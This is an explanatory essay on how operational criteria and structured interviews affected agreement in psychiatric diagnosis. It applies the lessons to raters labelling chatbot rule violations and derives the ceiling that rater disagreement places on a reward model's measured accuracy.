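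The group chose its criteria partly for reliability. It left "lack of guilt" out of the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, apparently because clinicians would find it too hard to judge consistently. It also left how much and how often a patient drank out of the criteria for alcoholism, because earlier research had found patients' reports of their drinking hard to verify. In that research, dropping the questions about amount and frequency had not changed the diagnosis for any of 96 people already identified as alcoholic.

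Other choices had less evidence behind them. The criteria for depression drew heavily on a 1957 paper by Cassidy and colleagues, which required six of ten symptoms. When another researcher asked Cassidy how he had chosen six, he answered, "It sounded about right." An arbitrary threshold can still improve agreement if everyone uses it.

Spitzer then revised and extended the criteria with Jean Endicott and Eli Robins, who had led the St Louis group. Their Research Diagnostic Criteria circulated from 1975 and appeared in a journal in 1978. They changed how psychiatrists counted symptoms of alcoholism. According to Hasin, the Feighner criteria required at least one symptom from each of three out of four groups, while the Research Diagnostic Criteria required any three symptoms from a list of 18. A person whose three symptoms all belonged to one group could therefore meet the later criteria but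 not the earlier ones. Because both sets are explicit, psychiatrists should agree if they follow the same one, but they may not if they follow different ones.

The third edition of the manual, DSM-III, brought such criteria into everyday practice in 1980. Spitzer, in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* (1989), recalls that it provided them for virtually all of its more than 200 disorders. The table compares the DSM-II paragraph on paranoid schizophrenia, reprinted in Psychiatric Times' *Diagnosing Schizophrenia from DSM-II to DSM-5* (2011), with the DSM-III criteria, transcribed in INHN's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of the American Psychiatric Association*.

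| | DSM-II paragraph | DSM-III criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Mainly delusions of persecution or grandeur, "often associated with hallucinations"; sometimes excessive religiosity; frequently a hostile attitude | At least one of six listed symptoms, such as a voice commenting on the person's behaviour; delusions or hallucinations of certain kinds, such as persecutory ones, must dominate |
| Decline | Not mentioned | A worsening in areas such as work, social relations and self-care |
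| Duration | Not mentioned | Continuous signs of illness for at least six months, with some signs still present |
| Exclusions | Not mentioned | Onset at 45 or later; a physical brain disorder or intellectual disability as the cause; a full depressive or manic syndrome, unless it began after the psychotic symptoms or was brief compared with them |

Words such as "often" and "frequently" describe a typical patient, whereas the DSM-III criteria specify what a patient must have to receive the diagnosis. Suppose a man of 30 has believed for three months that his neighbours are spying on him. He hears a voice describing what he does, and he has stopped going to work. The DSM-II paragraph fits him well. Under DSM-III, the voice alone satisfies the "at least one of" list, and his absence from work shows a decline, but he has not been ill for the required six months. His diagnosis is therefore schizophreniform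 disorder, which has the same criteria as schizophrenia except for a shorter duration.

Now suppose that he had become elated and talkative before the voice began, with racing thoughts and little need for sleep, and has stayed that way since. The mood exclusion rules out schizophrenia even if the voice lasts for years, and his doctor would consider a manic episode instead. Patients like him were among those whom New York and London psychiatrists diagnosed differently.

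The duration rule made diagnoses more consistent, but it also narrowed the definition of schizophrenia. Kendler and colleagues trace the Feighner version to Eli Robins's belief that schizophrenia is a deteriorating illness whose course matters more than the content of its delusions. When the rule entered DSM-III, it excluded many people whom American psychiatrists would previously have called schizophrenic. The Psychiatric Times article calls the six-month rule "a watershed" but dismisses many later rewordings of the schizophrenia entry as trivial.

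Some DSM-III lists required more than one symptom. A major depressive episode, for example, required a low mood or loss of interest, plus at least four of eight other symptoms. A patient could meet the four-symptom requirement in 163 ways, and two patients could both qualify without sharing any of the eight. Clinicians could count symptoms without deciding whether the patient resembled a typical case, but they still had to judge whether speech was "markedly illogical" or a mood disturbance "prominent". The manual gave no criteria for schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of schizophrenia and mood disorder, because psychiatrists had not agreed on how to define it.

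### Why criteria needed structured interviews

Explicit criteria cannot produce agreement if psychiatrists collect different facts. The exclusion for mania, for example, works only if the psychiatrist asks whether the patient has been manic. Aboraya and colleagues explain that clinicians in ordinary interviews focus on the most pressing complaint. They might record major depression when a patient arrives in low spirits and post-traumatic stress disorder when the same patient later describes nightmares and flashbacks, without checking whether the patient has both.

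A structured interview reduces information variance by making every interviewer cover the same topics. Researchers designed one, the Schedule for Affective Disorders and Schizophrenia, to go with the Research Diagnostic Criteria. Hasin reports that the combination was considerably more reliable than unstructured assessment for most diagnoses. Because the questions and the criteria changed together, that comparison can't show how much each contributed.

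The Diagnostic Interview Schedule let people without clinical training make diagnoses under the DSM-III, Feighner or Research Diagnostic Criteria. Lee Robins and colleagues tested it by having psychiatrists and lay interviewers independently question the same 216 people.

Interviewers also had to learn to rate answers in the same way. In *Changes in rating behaviour during the learning of a standardized psychiatric interview*, von Cranach and Cooper followed eight psychiatrists as they learned the US–UK project's method and found significant and consistent changes in their ratings. This kind of training addresses observation variance, which a list of questions does little to reduce.

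### The five sources in violation labels

Each source of variance has a counterpart when raters judge whether a chatbot broke Sparrow's rule against financial advice.

| Source | How two raters could come to disagree |
|---|---|
| Subject | The chatbot answers one question twice, explaining index funds the first time and telling the user to buy one the second time, and each rater sees a different answer |
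| Occasion | One rater judges a conversation halfway through, and the other judges it after the chatbot has recommended a fund |
| Information | Both judge the same reply, but only one can see the user's earlier message about their age and savings |
| Observation | Both read the whole conversation, but one overlooks the sentence that recommends a fund |
| Criterion | Both notice the remark that people in the user's position often buy index funds, but only one counts it as advice |

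Criterion variance includes different readings of a rule and different thresholds for a violation. Sparrow's rule already excludes general questions but doesn't define "general". A version in the style of DSM-III could require at least one of several acts, such as recommending a type of investment or telling users how much of their money to put into it. It could then exclude replies that only report what other people do, which would permit the index-fund remark. Alternatively, it could count such replies as violations when the user has described their own finances, which would forbid the remark. A duration requirement would make little sense because a single sentence can break the rule.

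The analogy is weaker for the first three sources, because a transcript doesn't change between ratings the way a patient can. A developer can remove subject and occasion variance by giving every rater the same finished conversation, and most information variance by showing all of it. Psychiatrists need recordings or written cases to do the same.

Even then, much disagreement can remain. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Doctors given the same case had the same clinical information, apart from translation and small local changes, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48. Two doctors would have agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often.

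A fixed transcript also leaves every rater with the same gaps in information. A psychiatrist can fill such gaps in a structured interview by asking, for example, whether the patient has ever been manic, but a rater can't ask the user in a saved conversation whether they were planning to invest. Raters may then agree because none of them has the fact that would have changed the label.

The other large difference is that a rule has an author, so if raters disagree about the index-fund reply, the developer can ask the people who wrote the rule whether they meant to forbid it. Nobody can settle the boundaries of schizophrenia that way, so psychiatrists have to look for indirect evidence. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes five kinds that the St Louis researchers used: clinical features, exclusion of other disorders, family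 studies, laboratory data and follow-up. In one follow-up that Kendler and colleagues describe, 74% of people diagnosed with alcoholism received the same diagnosis eight or nine years later.

Developers need such evidence less, because they can decide what a rule covers. But the people who wrote the rule may never have considered index funds, or may disagree about them. If they meant "financial advice" in its legal sense, whether the rule covers index funds depends partly on regulators. And raters won't know from a ruling on one reply how to judge a later reply about government bonds, unless the rule's writers also write down the principle behind the ruling.

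## Did operational criteria make psychiatrists agree?

Operational criteria probably made psychiatrists agree more, but by less than DSM-III's developers announced in 1980. Agreement tends to be highest when clinicians ask every patient the same questions and check each criterion. In routine practice they seldom do either, and two clinicians who see the same patient still often give different diagnoses.

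### The DSM-III field trials

While DSM-III was in draft, Spitzer's team invited clinicians across the United States to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. Some pairs held joint interviews, in which one clinician questioned the patient and both made a diagnosis. Others interviewed the patient separately. The first phase covered 281 adults. For the main psychiatric disorders, Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979), in *DSM-III field trials*, reported an overall kappa of 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. For personality and specific developmental disorders, which the manual listed separately, kappa was 0.61 for joint interviews and 0.54 for separate ones.

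Two clinicians in a joint interview hear the same answers, so they can differ only in what they notice and how they classify it. Separate interviews are closer to what happens when a patient changes hospitals. The drop from 0.78 to 0.66 therefore gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from the interviewing, although the two groups contained different patients.

Both figures look better than the older record. In 1974 Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 and averaged 0.52, according to *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (Kirk and Kutchins, 1994). But nobody had asked clinicians to diagnose comparable patients with the old manual and the new one, so the improvement could have come from different patients or keener clinicians. Even if the new manual caused the improvement, the criteria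 were only one of its changes. Spitzer, Forman and Nee also credited the reorganised classification, the fuller descriptions of disorders and the separate listing of personality disorders.

Kirk and Kutchins also found that some of the published kappas were based on very few patients. Of 13 kappas for children's disorders in the first phase, six were 1.0. Three of those six were each based on one patient with the disorder, one on two patients, and two on four. A kappa based on one patient is almost meaningless, because it is 1 if both clinicians diagnose the disorder in that patient and nobody else, and 0 if one of them misses it.

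The trials also counted agreement by broad class. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder, that counted as perfect agreement because both are personality disorders. In three of the four comparisons that Kirk and Kutchins could make, average kappas were lower in the second phase of the trials than in the first.

Helena Kraemer, a statistician who worked on the later DSM-5 trials, and her colleagues criticised how the data had been collected. Clinicians chose which patients to include, and the organisers trusted them to work independently and to report every result. A pair could have left out a confusing patient or discussed a case before writing down their diagnoses, and either would raise kappa. Only three diagnostic groups had 25 or more cases, and the reports gave no confidence intervals, so readers could not tell a stable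 result from a lucky one. These problems mean that 0.66 is probably too high an estimate for ordinary clinics, though they don't show that the clinicians cheated or that agreement had not improved.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The trials for the fifth edition dealt with most of these problems. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports results from eleven academic centres. Staff screened consecutive patients and grouped them by existing diagnosis or symptoms to recruit enough people with rarer disorders. They then randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who did not know the earlier diagnoses and saw the patient between four hours and two weeks apart. Each clinician interviewed in their usual way, then used a computer checklist to record which criteria supported their diagnosis. Patients with several disorders or unclear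 symptoms stayed in the sample.

The table gives kappas for some of the 23 diagnoses that had enough patients for a reasonably precise estimate. Where several centres studied a diagnosis, the kappa combines their results.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children and adolescents) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
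| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Major depressive disorder (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |

A proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression had a kappa of about zero in adults, so two clinicians agreed on it about as often as they would by chance.

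Kappa is easier to interpret as a pair of probabilities. If a share P of patients receives a diagnosis, and both clinicians make it equally often, the probability that the second clinician makes it is:

κ + P(1 − κ), if the first clinician made it

P(1 − κ), if the first clinician did not

At the Houston centre, clinicians diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. The second clinician therefore had a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first had diagnosed it, and a 27% chance if the first had not. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same centre, the kappa was 0.69 and the chances were 82% and 13%.

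The low figure for depression is surprising, because depression is one of the most common diagnoses and its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. Regier and colleagues point to patients who have several disorders at once. Suppose a veteran meets the full criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four, and another decides that post-traumatic stress disorder accounts for every symptom. They agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three, though they may have observed the same symptoms. DSM-III had limited such disagreements by letting some diagnoses exclude others, but later editions removed many of those exclusions.

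Agreement also differed sharply between centres that used the same criteria. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, though clinicians diagnosed it in similar shares of patients (25% at Mayo and 28% in San Antonio). Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Differences in the patients or the clinicians must have mattered a great deal, since the criteria were worded the same at every centre.

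In Boberg and colleagues' comparison of different periods, kappa for schizophrenia was 0.57 in the studies that Spitzer and Fleiss recalculated, 0.81 in the DSM-III trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials. The stricter design of the DSM-5 trials would have lowered kappa even if psychiatrists' skill had stayed the same, so the drop does not necessarily mean that they became worse at diagnosing schizophrenia after 1980. But the comparison gives little support to the belief, common in the 1980s, that DSM-III had solved the problem of disagreement.

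### What counts as good agreement?

The standard for judging agreement had loosened by the time the DSM-5 results appeared. Spitzer and Fleiss had called a kappa satisfactory only above about 0.7, and the DSM-III team used a similar threshold for good agreement. The DSM-5 team called 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". Agreement was good or very good on that scale for 14 of the 23 diagnoses, but by the older standard it was clearly satisfactory only for major neurocognitive disorder and close to the threshold for a few others.

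Kraemer and her colleagues had defended lower expectations before the results came out. They compared psychiatry with the rest of medicine, where two doctors who read the same X-ray or scan commonly reach kappas between 0.4 and 0.6. Agreement can be lower still when two doctors examine the same patient separately, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the colour of the inner eyelid and 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections. Kraemer's group saw no reason to expect psychiatrists to do much better, because they rely on what patients tell them.

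They also argued that a low kappa can still be informative when a disorder is rare. If 5% of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.2, a patient with a positive first diagnosis has a 24% chance of a positive second one, six times the 4% chance for other patients. Still, about three in four positive first diagnoses are not confirmed, which matters if treatment starts after one interview.

Spitzer and his colleagues replied that DSM-III had already done better. Clinicians in that trial had reached a kappa of 0.66 in separate interviews with real patients, so Spitzer's group thought at least 0.6 was achievable and anything lower was a cause for concern. They added that the researchers who studied skin infections had themselves described the agreement they found as poor, and argued that psychiatry should not accept reliability that other doctors considered inadequate.

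Kraemer's group has the stronger argument about what the older trials measured, because the 0.66 came from patients whom the clinicians had chosen. Spitzer's figure also fell short of the 0.7 that his own team had treated as good. But on the new DSM-5 scale, the average of 0.52 from the studies before DSM-III would count as "good", even though Spitzer and Fleiss had used it to show that diagnosis was unreliable.

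Kirk and Kutchins had already pointed out that a kappa value doesn't determine which word should describe it, and that Spitzer and Fleiss had reasons to choose gloomy words in 1974, when they were promoting a remedy. The same caution applies to violation labels. The alpha of 0.53 among Sparrow's raters would be "good" by the DSM-5 standard but poor by Krippendorff's convention, where the cutoff is 0.67. The underlying probabilities are more useful than either word.

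### The same written cases in 19 countries

The international study of written cases by Boberg and colleagues found an alpha of 0.48. Each doctor diagnosed one or two of nine cases using the World Health Organization's classification, ICD-10, which also has operational criteria. The researchers took two cases from a published ICD-10 casebook and wrote each of the other seven to meet the criteria for a particular disorder. Senior psychiatrists reviewed the intended diagnoses for the new cases.

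Doctors chose the intended diagnosis 66% of the time overall, but the rate averaged 43% on the four cases of schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder and 84% on the other five. A different mix of cases would have produced a different overall alpha, so 0.48 is not a fixed property of psychiatric diagnosis.

The errors also clustered on particular wrong diagnoses. In one schizophrenia case, 41% of doctors chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia; in another, 45% chose a personality disorder and 43% schizophrenia. Yet 92% recognised obsessive-compulsive disorder in a case written to show it plainly. Boberg and colleagues suspect that many doctors focused on the most striking symptom, such as an obsession, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which take precedence under ICD-10.

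In these two cases the intended diagnosis came second, so a majority vote among more doctors would have confirmed the error. If the doctors had just made slips, their wrong answers should have been scattered across the list of 30 disorders, and the intended diagnosis would probably still have been the most popular. Calling the majority answer an error assumes that the reference diagnosis is right, but Boberg and colleagues call their reference diagnoses informed points of comparison and do not treat them as definitive truth.

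Specialist training made little difference. Alpha was 0.50 for qualified psychiatrists and 0.45 for both trainees and other doctors, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The researchers asked doctors for a diagnosis and let them reach it by any method, without telling them to go through the ICD-10 criteria step by step. The study therefore measured agreement among doctors whose profession has had operational criteria for decades, but not how well they would agree if they followed those criteria. A doctor who checked the criteria in order would have had to consider the psychotic symptoms before settling on obsessive-compulsive disorder, and might have reached a different diagnosis.

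### Do clinicians apply the criteria?

Many clinicians diagnose by comparing a patient with a mental picture of a typical case, called a prototype. They may have built that picture partly from the criteria in training, but they do not normally count symptoms against a list. Researchers at a teaching hospital in Rio de Janeiro tested whether counting symptoms would change clinicians' diagnoses.

The first study, *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses* (Rocha Neto, Sinem and colleagues, 2022), compared trainee psychiatrists' existing diagnoses with those they made after checking the ICD-10 criteria. Three of the 30 invited trainees took part, and they reviewed 146 of their own patients. Kappa between the two sets of diagnoses was 0.77. Excluding a group with only two patients, it was highest for schizophrenia and related disorders (0.91) and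 lowest for personality disorders (0.58). The researchers concluded that trainees need to learn the criteria but don't need to tick them off for each patient.

This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The trainees had known most of these patients for over a year, and in checking their own work they could confirm what they already believed. Another clinician might have found the same criteria unmet. Agreement between a person's first and second opinions is also a poor measure of agreement between two people.

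A larger group of trainees changed their diagnoses more often. In *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians’ opinion on the diagnosis* (Rocha Neto, Lessa and colleagues, 2024), 17 trainees each reviewed five patients, and 29.4% of the diagnoses moved to a different group of disorders. Of 20 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 19 stayed in the same group, compared with only 5 of 12 patients with depression. The researchers classed 20.2% of diagnoses as changing in a way that could affect treatment, but their breakdown of the changes adds up to 14 of 84 patients, or 17%.

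The paper's title is based on a Stuart–Maxwell test that found no significant change. This test compares the total number of patients in each category before and after. If three patients move from depression to anxiety and three others move the other way, the totals stay the same and the test detects no change, even though six people have new diagnoses. The breakdown of the changes implies a kappa of about 0.63 between the trainees' two opinions. Applying the criteria changed some diagnoses, but the study cannot show whether the new ones were better.

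A third study from the same hospital, *Non-Standard Diagnostic Assessment reliability in psychiatry* (Rocha Neto, Telles-Correia and colleagues, 2024), measured diagnostic agreement when patients moved to a new clinician, who assessed them with an ordinary interview. Across 739 reassessments of 99 patients, kappa was 0.70, well above most results from the DSM-5 trials. The researchers warn that clinicians tend to keep the diagnosis they inherit, which can make agreement look better than it is. The DSM-5 trials had concealed earlier diagnoses to prevent this.

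Routine diagnoses can also differ greatly from those of a structured interview. *A comparison of the Diagnostic Interview Schedule and clinical diagnosis* (Erdman, Klein and colleagues, 1987) compared the chart diagnoses of 220 psychiatric patients with the results of lay interviewers using that schedule. Kappa averaged 0.14 over 13 categories, and the highest was 0.39. The charts were not necessarily wrong, since clinicians knew things that a lay interviewer would not, and they may have recorded only the disorder they were treating. But a researcher who selected patients by interview and a doctor who relied on charts would often have applied the same diagnosis to different people.

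### Criteria with a structured interview

Agreement can be much higher when clinicians have the same information and must go through the list of criteria. In *Comparison of Composite International Diagnostic Interview and clinical DSM‐III‐R criteria checklist diagnoses*, Janca, Robins and colleagues asked psychiatrists to complete a checklist of criteria while watching a structured interview or after conducting one. The psychiatrists' diagnoses matched those from the interview's own scoring with a kappa of 0.78. The study covered only 20 interviews, but it comes closer than the others to testing the criteria themselves, because the psychiatrists had little room to collect different facts or skip a criterion.

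Results are less consistent when two people interview the patient separately. Kirk and Kutchins describe a 1992 study in which pairs of experienced professionals assessed 592 people using a structured interview for DSM-III-R, the revised third edition. The interviewers had been through several rounds of training. The average kappa was 0.61 for psychiatric patients and 0.37 for non-patients. Part of that gap is expected because disorders are rarer outside clinics, and kappa falls as a disorder becomes rarer. Kirk and Kutchins took the results as a sign that reliability had hardly improved in thirty years. Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt (1994) reviewed research on the same interview and judged it highly reliable for most disorders.

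For depression, a newer structured interview gave far better agreement than the DSM-5 field trials. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers questioned 60 people twice, about nine days apart, without knowing the first result. Kappa for major depression was 0.77, compared with 0.28 in the field trials, although both used DSM-5 diagnoses. The samples differed, and with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95, but even 0.60 is well above the field trials' result. Structure did not help equally with every disorder, since kappa for social anxiety disorder was only 0.30.

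Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis*, combined 93 studies and found average kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for the main groups of disorders. Chance explained only 3% to 24% of the variation in kappas between studies. The rest reflected real differences in patients, methods or raters, so the averages are hard to apply to any particular clinic.

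None of these studies compared manuals with and without criteria while keeping the interview and training the same, so the separate effect of the wording is uncertain. Most plausibly, explicit criteria make high agreement possible, but clinicians reach it mainly when somebody also controls what they ask and makes them check each item. Similarly, if a developer replaces "Do not offer financial advice" with a detailed list, the labels may change very little if raters read the list once and then judge each reply by their general impression of what advice looks like. Asking raters to record an answer for every item would at least show whether they had used the list.

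## How does disagreement limit a reward model's accuracy?

If two raters agree on 80% of conversations, even the best possible reward model will match a rater's label at most about 89% of the time, and perhaps only 80%, depending on why the raters disagree. This ceiling applies to scores on a test that uses the raters' labels. If the errors in the training labels are random, the model needs more labels but can still learn the right answers with enough of them, so an almost perfect model can score only 85% on its test.

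### When every conversation has a right answer

In the simplest case, each conversation either breaks the rule or doesn't, and raters sometimes get it wrong. Suppose every rater has the same probability e of giving the wrong label, and one rater's mistakes don't make another's more or less likely. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, which has probability e². Their raw agreement is therefore:

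a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

A perfect model matches a rater whenever the rater is right, so its expected score is 1 − e. Developers can't observe e directly, but they can measure a and work backwards. Since (1 − 2e)² = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = 2a − 1, the ceiling is:

1 − e = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When two raters agree 80% of the time (a = 0.80), the square root is 0.775 and the ceiling on the model's measured accuracy is 0.887, so each rater is wrong about 11% of the time. A perfect model matches a rater more often than a second rater does because it makes no mistakes.

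An imperfect model disagrees with a label if the model is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, the two probabilities add up to:

measured error = e + (1 − 2e) × true error

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves this relation, which goes back to Angluin and Laird (1988). The table applies it to raters who agree 80% of the time.

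| True accuracy | Expected score against one rater |
|---|---|
| 100% | 88.7% |
| 95% | 84.9% |
| 90% | 81.0% |
| 80% | 73.2% |

The expected scores stay in the same order, so developers can still use noisy labels to choose the better of two models. But a true difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3.9 points, which is harder to detect. On a test of 160 conversations, about the size of Sparrow's, the standard error of a score near 85% is almost 3 points.

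Agreement limits the score even when raters aren't equally accurate. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that the average accuracy of a large pool of raters can't exceed roughly the square root of their average raw agreement. At 80% agreement the limit is 0.894, only slightly above the 0.887 for equally accurate raters. They assume that one rater being right about an item doesn't make another less likely to be right. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies, so they agree at least that often.

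Xu and colleagues also give a condition under which a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its measured score. For yes/no labels, the model must be right more often than not on the items whose human labels are wrong. A model that has learned its raters' shared mistakes can fail this condition. If the raters wrongly treat every mention of index funds as financial advice, and the model does the same, the test will count those errors as correct.

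### Spearman's attenuation formula

When half of the labels mark violations, two raters would agree half of the time by chance. If they actually agree at rate a and each errs at rate e, kappa is (a − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2a − 1, which equals (1 − 2e)². The correlation between a rater's label and the right answer is 1 − 2e, the square root of kappa.

This is a special case of a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. He wanted to know how far errors of measurement weaken the correlation between two quantities, an effect known as attenuation:

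observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Let X be the model's answer and Y the rater's label. A perfect model has a true correlation of 1 with the right answer and makes no random errors, so its reliability is also 1. The observed correlation between X and Y is then the square root of the label's reliability, which kappa measures here. A kappa of 0.60 gives a correlation of 0.775. With balanced labels, accuracy is (1 + correlation) / 2, which again comes to 0.887.

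Because the limit on correlation is the square root of kappa, moderate agreement limits a model less than one might expect from kappa alone. A kappa of 0.50 still allows a correlation of up to 0.71 and an accuracy of up to 0.85.

### When raters interpret the rule differently

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. When careful raters split over the index-fund remark, for example, there may be no right answer to count errors against. In that case, the calculation can start from p, the share of a large pool of raters who would call a given conversation a violation.

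A model best predicts the answer of a rater picked at random from that pool by giving the majority's answer, which matches with probability max(p, 1 − p). The accuracy ceiling is the mean of max(p, 1 − p) over all conversations. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) expresses the same limit as the lowest possible error, called the Bayes error, which is the mean of min(p, 1 − p).

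If a fraction p of raters see a violation, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 70%, they agree only 58% of the time, while the majority answer matches a random rater 70% of the time.

Let u = |2p − 1| be the majority's lead on a conversation, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous pool. The majority answer matches a random rater with probability (1 + u) / 2, and two raters agree with probability (1 + u²) / 2. Raw agreement a therefore determines the mean of u², which is 2a − 1, but the ceiling depends on the mean of u.

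The mean of u can't be smaller than the mean of u², because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It also can't exceed the square root of the mean of u², because the mean of a set of squares is never below the square of their mean. Together these facts give:

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

At 80% agreement, the ceiling on accuracy lies between 0.80 and 0.887. It is 0.887 when raters split about 89 to 11 on every conversation, as they would if they made independent mistakes at a constant rate. It falls to 0.80 when raters are unanimous on 60% of conversations and evenly split on the other 40%. A rule with many obvious cases and a disputed boundary, such as "Do not offer financial advice", would produce a pattern closer to the second.

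Raters' opinion could be unanimous on some conversations and evenly split on the rest, or it could divide 89 to 11 on every conversation. Two ratings per conversation aren't enough to distinguish these patterns. With balanced labels, both give two "yes" answers on 40% of conversations, two "no" answers on 40%, and one of each on 20%. A third rating doesn't help, because all three raters agree on 70% of conversations either way. With four ratings, raters split two against two on 15% of conversations under the first pattern and 6% under the second. A developer who wants to know the accuracy ceiling therefore needs at least four independent ratings for each conversation in a sample.

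The next table applies these limits to the two alphas for Sparrow's raters, treating alpha as kappa and assuming balanced labels.

| Label | Alpha | Raw agreement, and lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any specific harm rule | 0.53 | 0.765 | 0.864 |
| General harm rule | 0.37 | 0.685 | 0.804 |

The ranges overlap, so higher agreement doesn't guarantee a higher ceiling on accuracy. The general rule could have the higher ceiling if disagreement about it came from scattered mistakes by individual raters, while most disagreement about the specific rules came from conversations that split raters evenly.

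Many researchers have treated agreement itself as the limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. With raw agreement and yes/no labels, this is exactly true only at the bottom of the range.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this claim with two simulated raters. Each item had a score x, and each rater independently labelled it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and the researchers fitted a simple model to the combined labels. On 100 new items, the average kappa over 100 repetitions was about 0.16 between the two raters and about 0.35 between the model and the raters.

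These results fit the formulas above. With balanced labels, a kappa of 0.16 means 58% raw agreement and an accuracy ceiling between 0.58 and 0.70. The model's kappa of 0.35 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.68. The model did better than the raters because it always gave the more likely answer, while each rater often gave the less likely one by chance.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues gave the model only some of the information that the raters used. The model still scored above the raters' agreement in most conditions, but it scored below it in some, especially when the missing information was important and the model's answers were noisy. They suggest that agreement may have looked like a ceiling for so long because older models lacked much of the information that raters used.

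The ceiling on accuracy also depends on whose labels the test uses. If an AI judge always gives the same verdict on the same conversation, its labels contain no random error, so a reward model could in principle match them 100% of the time, though this would show only that the model reproduces the judge's verdicts.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few raters

Averaging the majority's share of raters across conversations overestimates the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy when each conversation has few raters. Suppose the whole pool of raters is evenly split on a conversation, so that no model can match more than half of them. Three raters chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one the rest of the time. Their average majority share is therefore 75%, although the true ceiling for that conversation is 50%.

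With two or three ratings per conversation, the method always gives (1 + a) / 2 on average, where a is the rate at which two raters agree. If raters agree 80% of the time, the average estimate is 0.90, which is higher than any ceiling possible at that level of agreement. A developer who relied on this estimate would conclude that a model scoring 0.85 could still improve, even if no model could score higher.

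Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimated minimum error is never too high on average. They also show that with m raters per item, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for clear items but only to 1/√m for evenly split ones. For a two-class image dataset with about 50 labels per image, the bias was at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas an earlier bound had allowed for 56. Few developers collect 50 labels for every conversation, but they could do so for a small sample.

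Developers could also ask an AI judge for probabilities instead of collecting many votes. Ushio and colleagues warn that these probabilities can mislead even if they are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 30% of the conversations given a 30% probability are violations. If 16% of conversations were violations, a judge that gave every conversation a 16% probability would be calibrated, but its answers would imply an accuracy ceiling of 84% even if every case were clear. Ushio and colleagues show that a standard recalibration method solves this problem if the judge ranks the conversations correctly.

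The image data also shows that raters' working conditions affect the estimated limit. People labelled heavily shrunken pictures, and the uncertainty in their answers implied a minimum error higher than one model had already achieved. This was possible because the model was tested on labels that people had originally given under easier conditions. Similarly, a ceiling calculated from raters who saw only a chatbot's last message would not apply to a test labelled by raters who read the whole conversation.

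Some researchers estimate ceilings from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no label it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when raters are unanimous and 1 bit when they are evenly split. Fano's inequality converts entropy into a minimum error. For one conversation with a yes/no label, this minimum is exactly min(p, 1 − p), so entropy adds nothing to the earlier formula. A developer who averages the entropies before converting them can underestimate the minimum error. If raters are unanimous on half of the conversations and evenly split on the rest, average entropy is 0.5 bits, which converts to a minimum error of 11%, but the true minimum is 25%.

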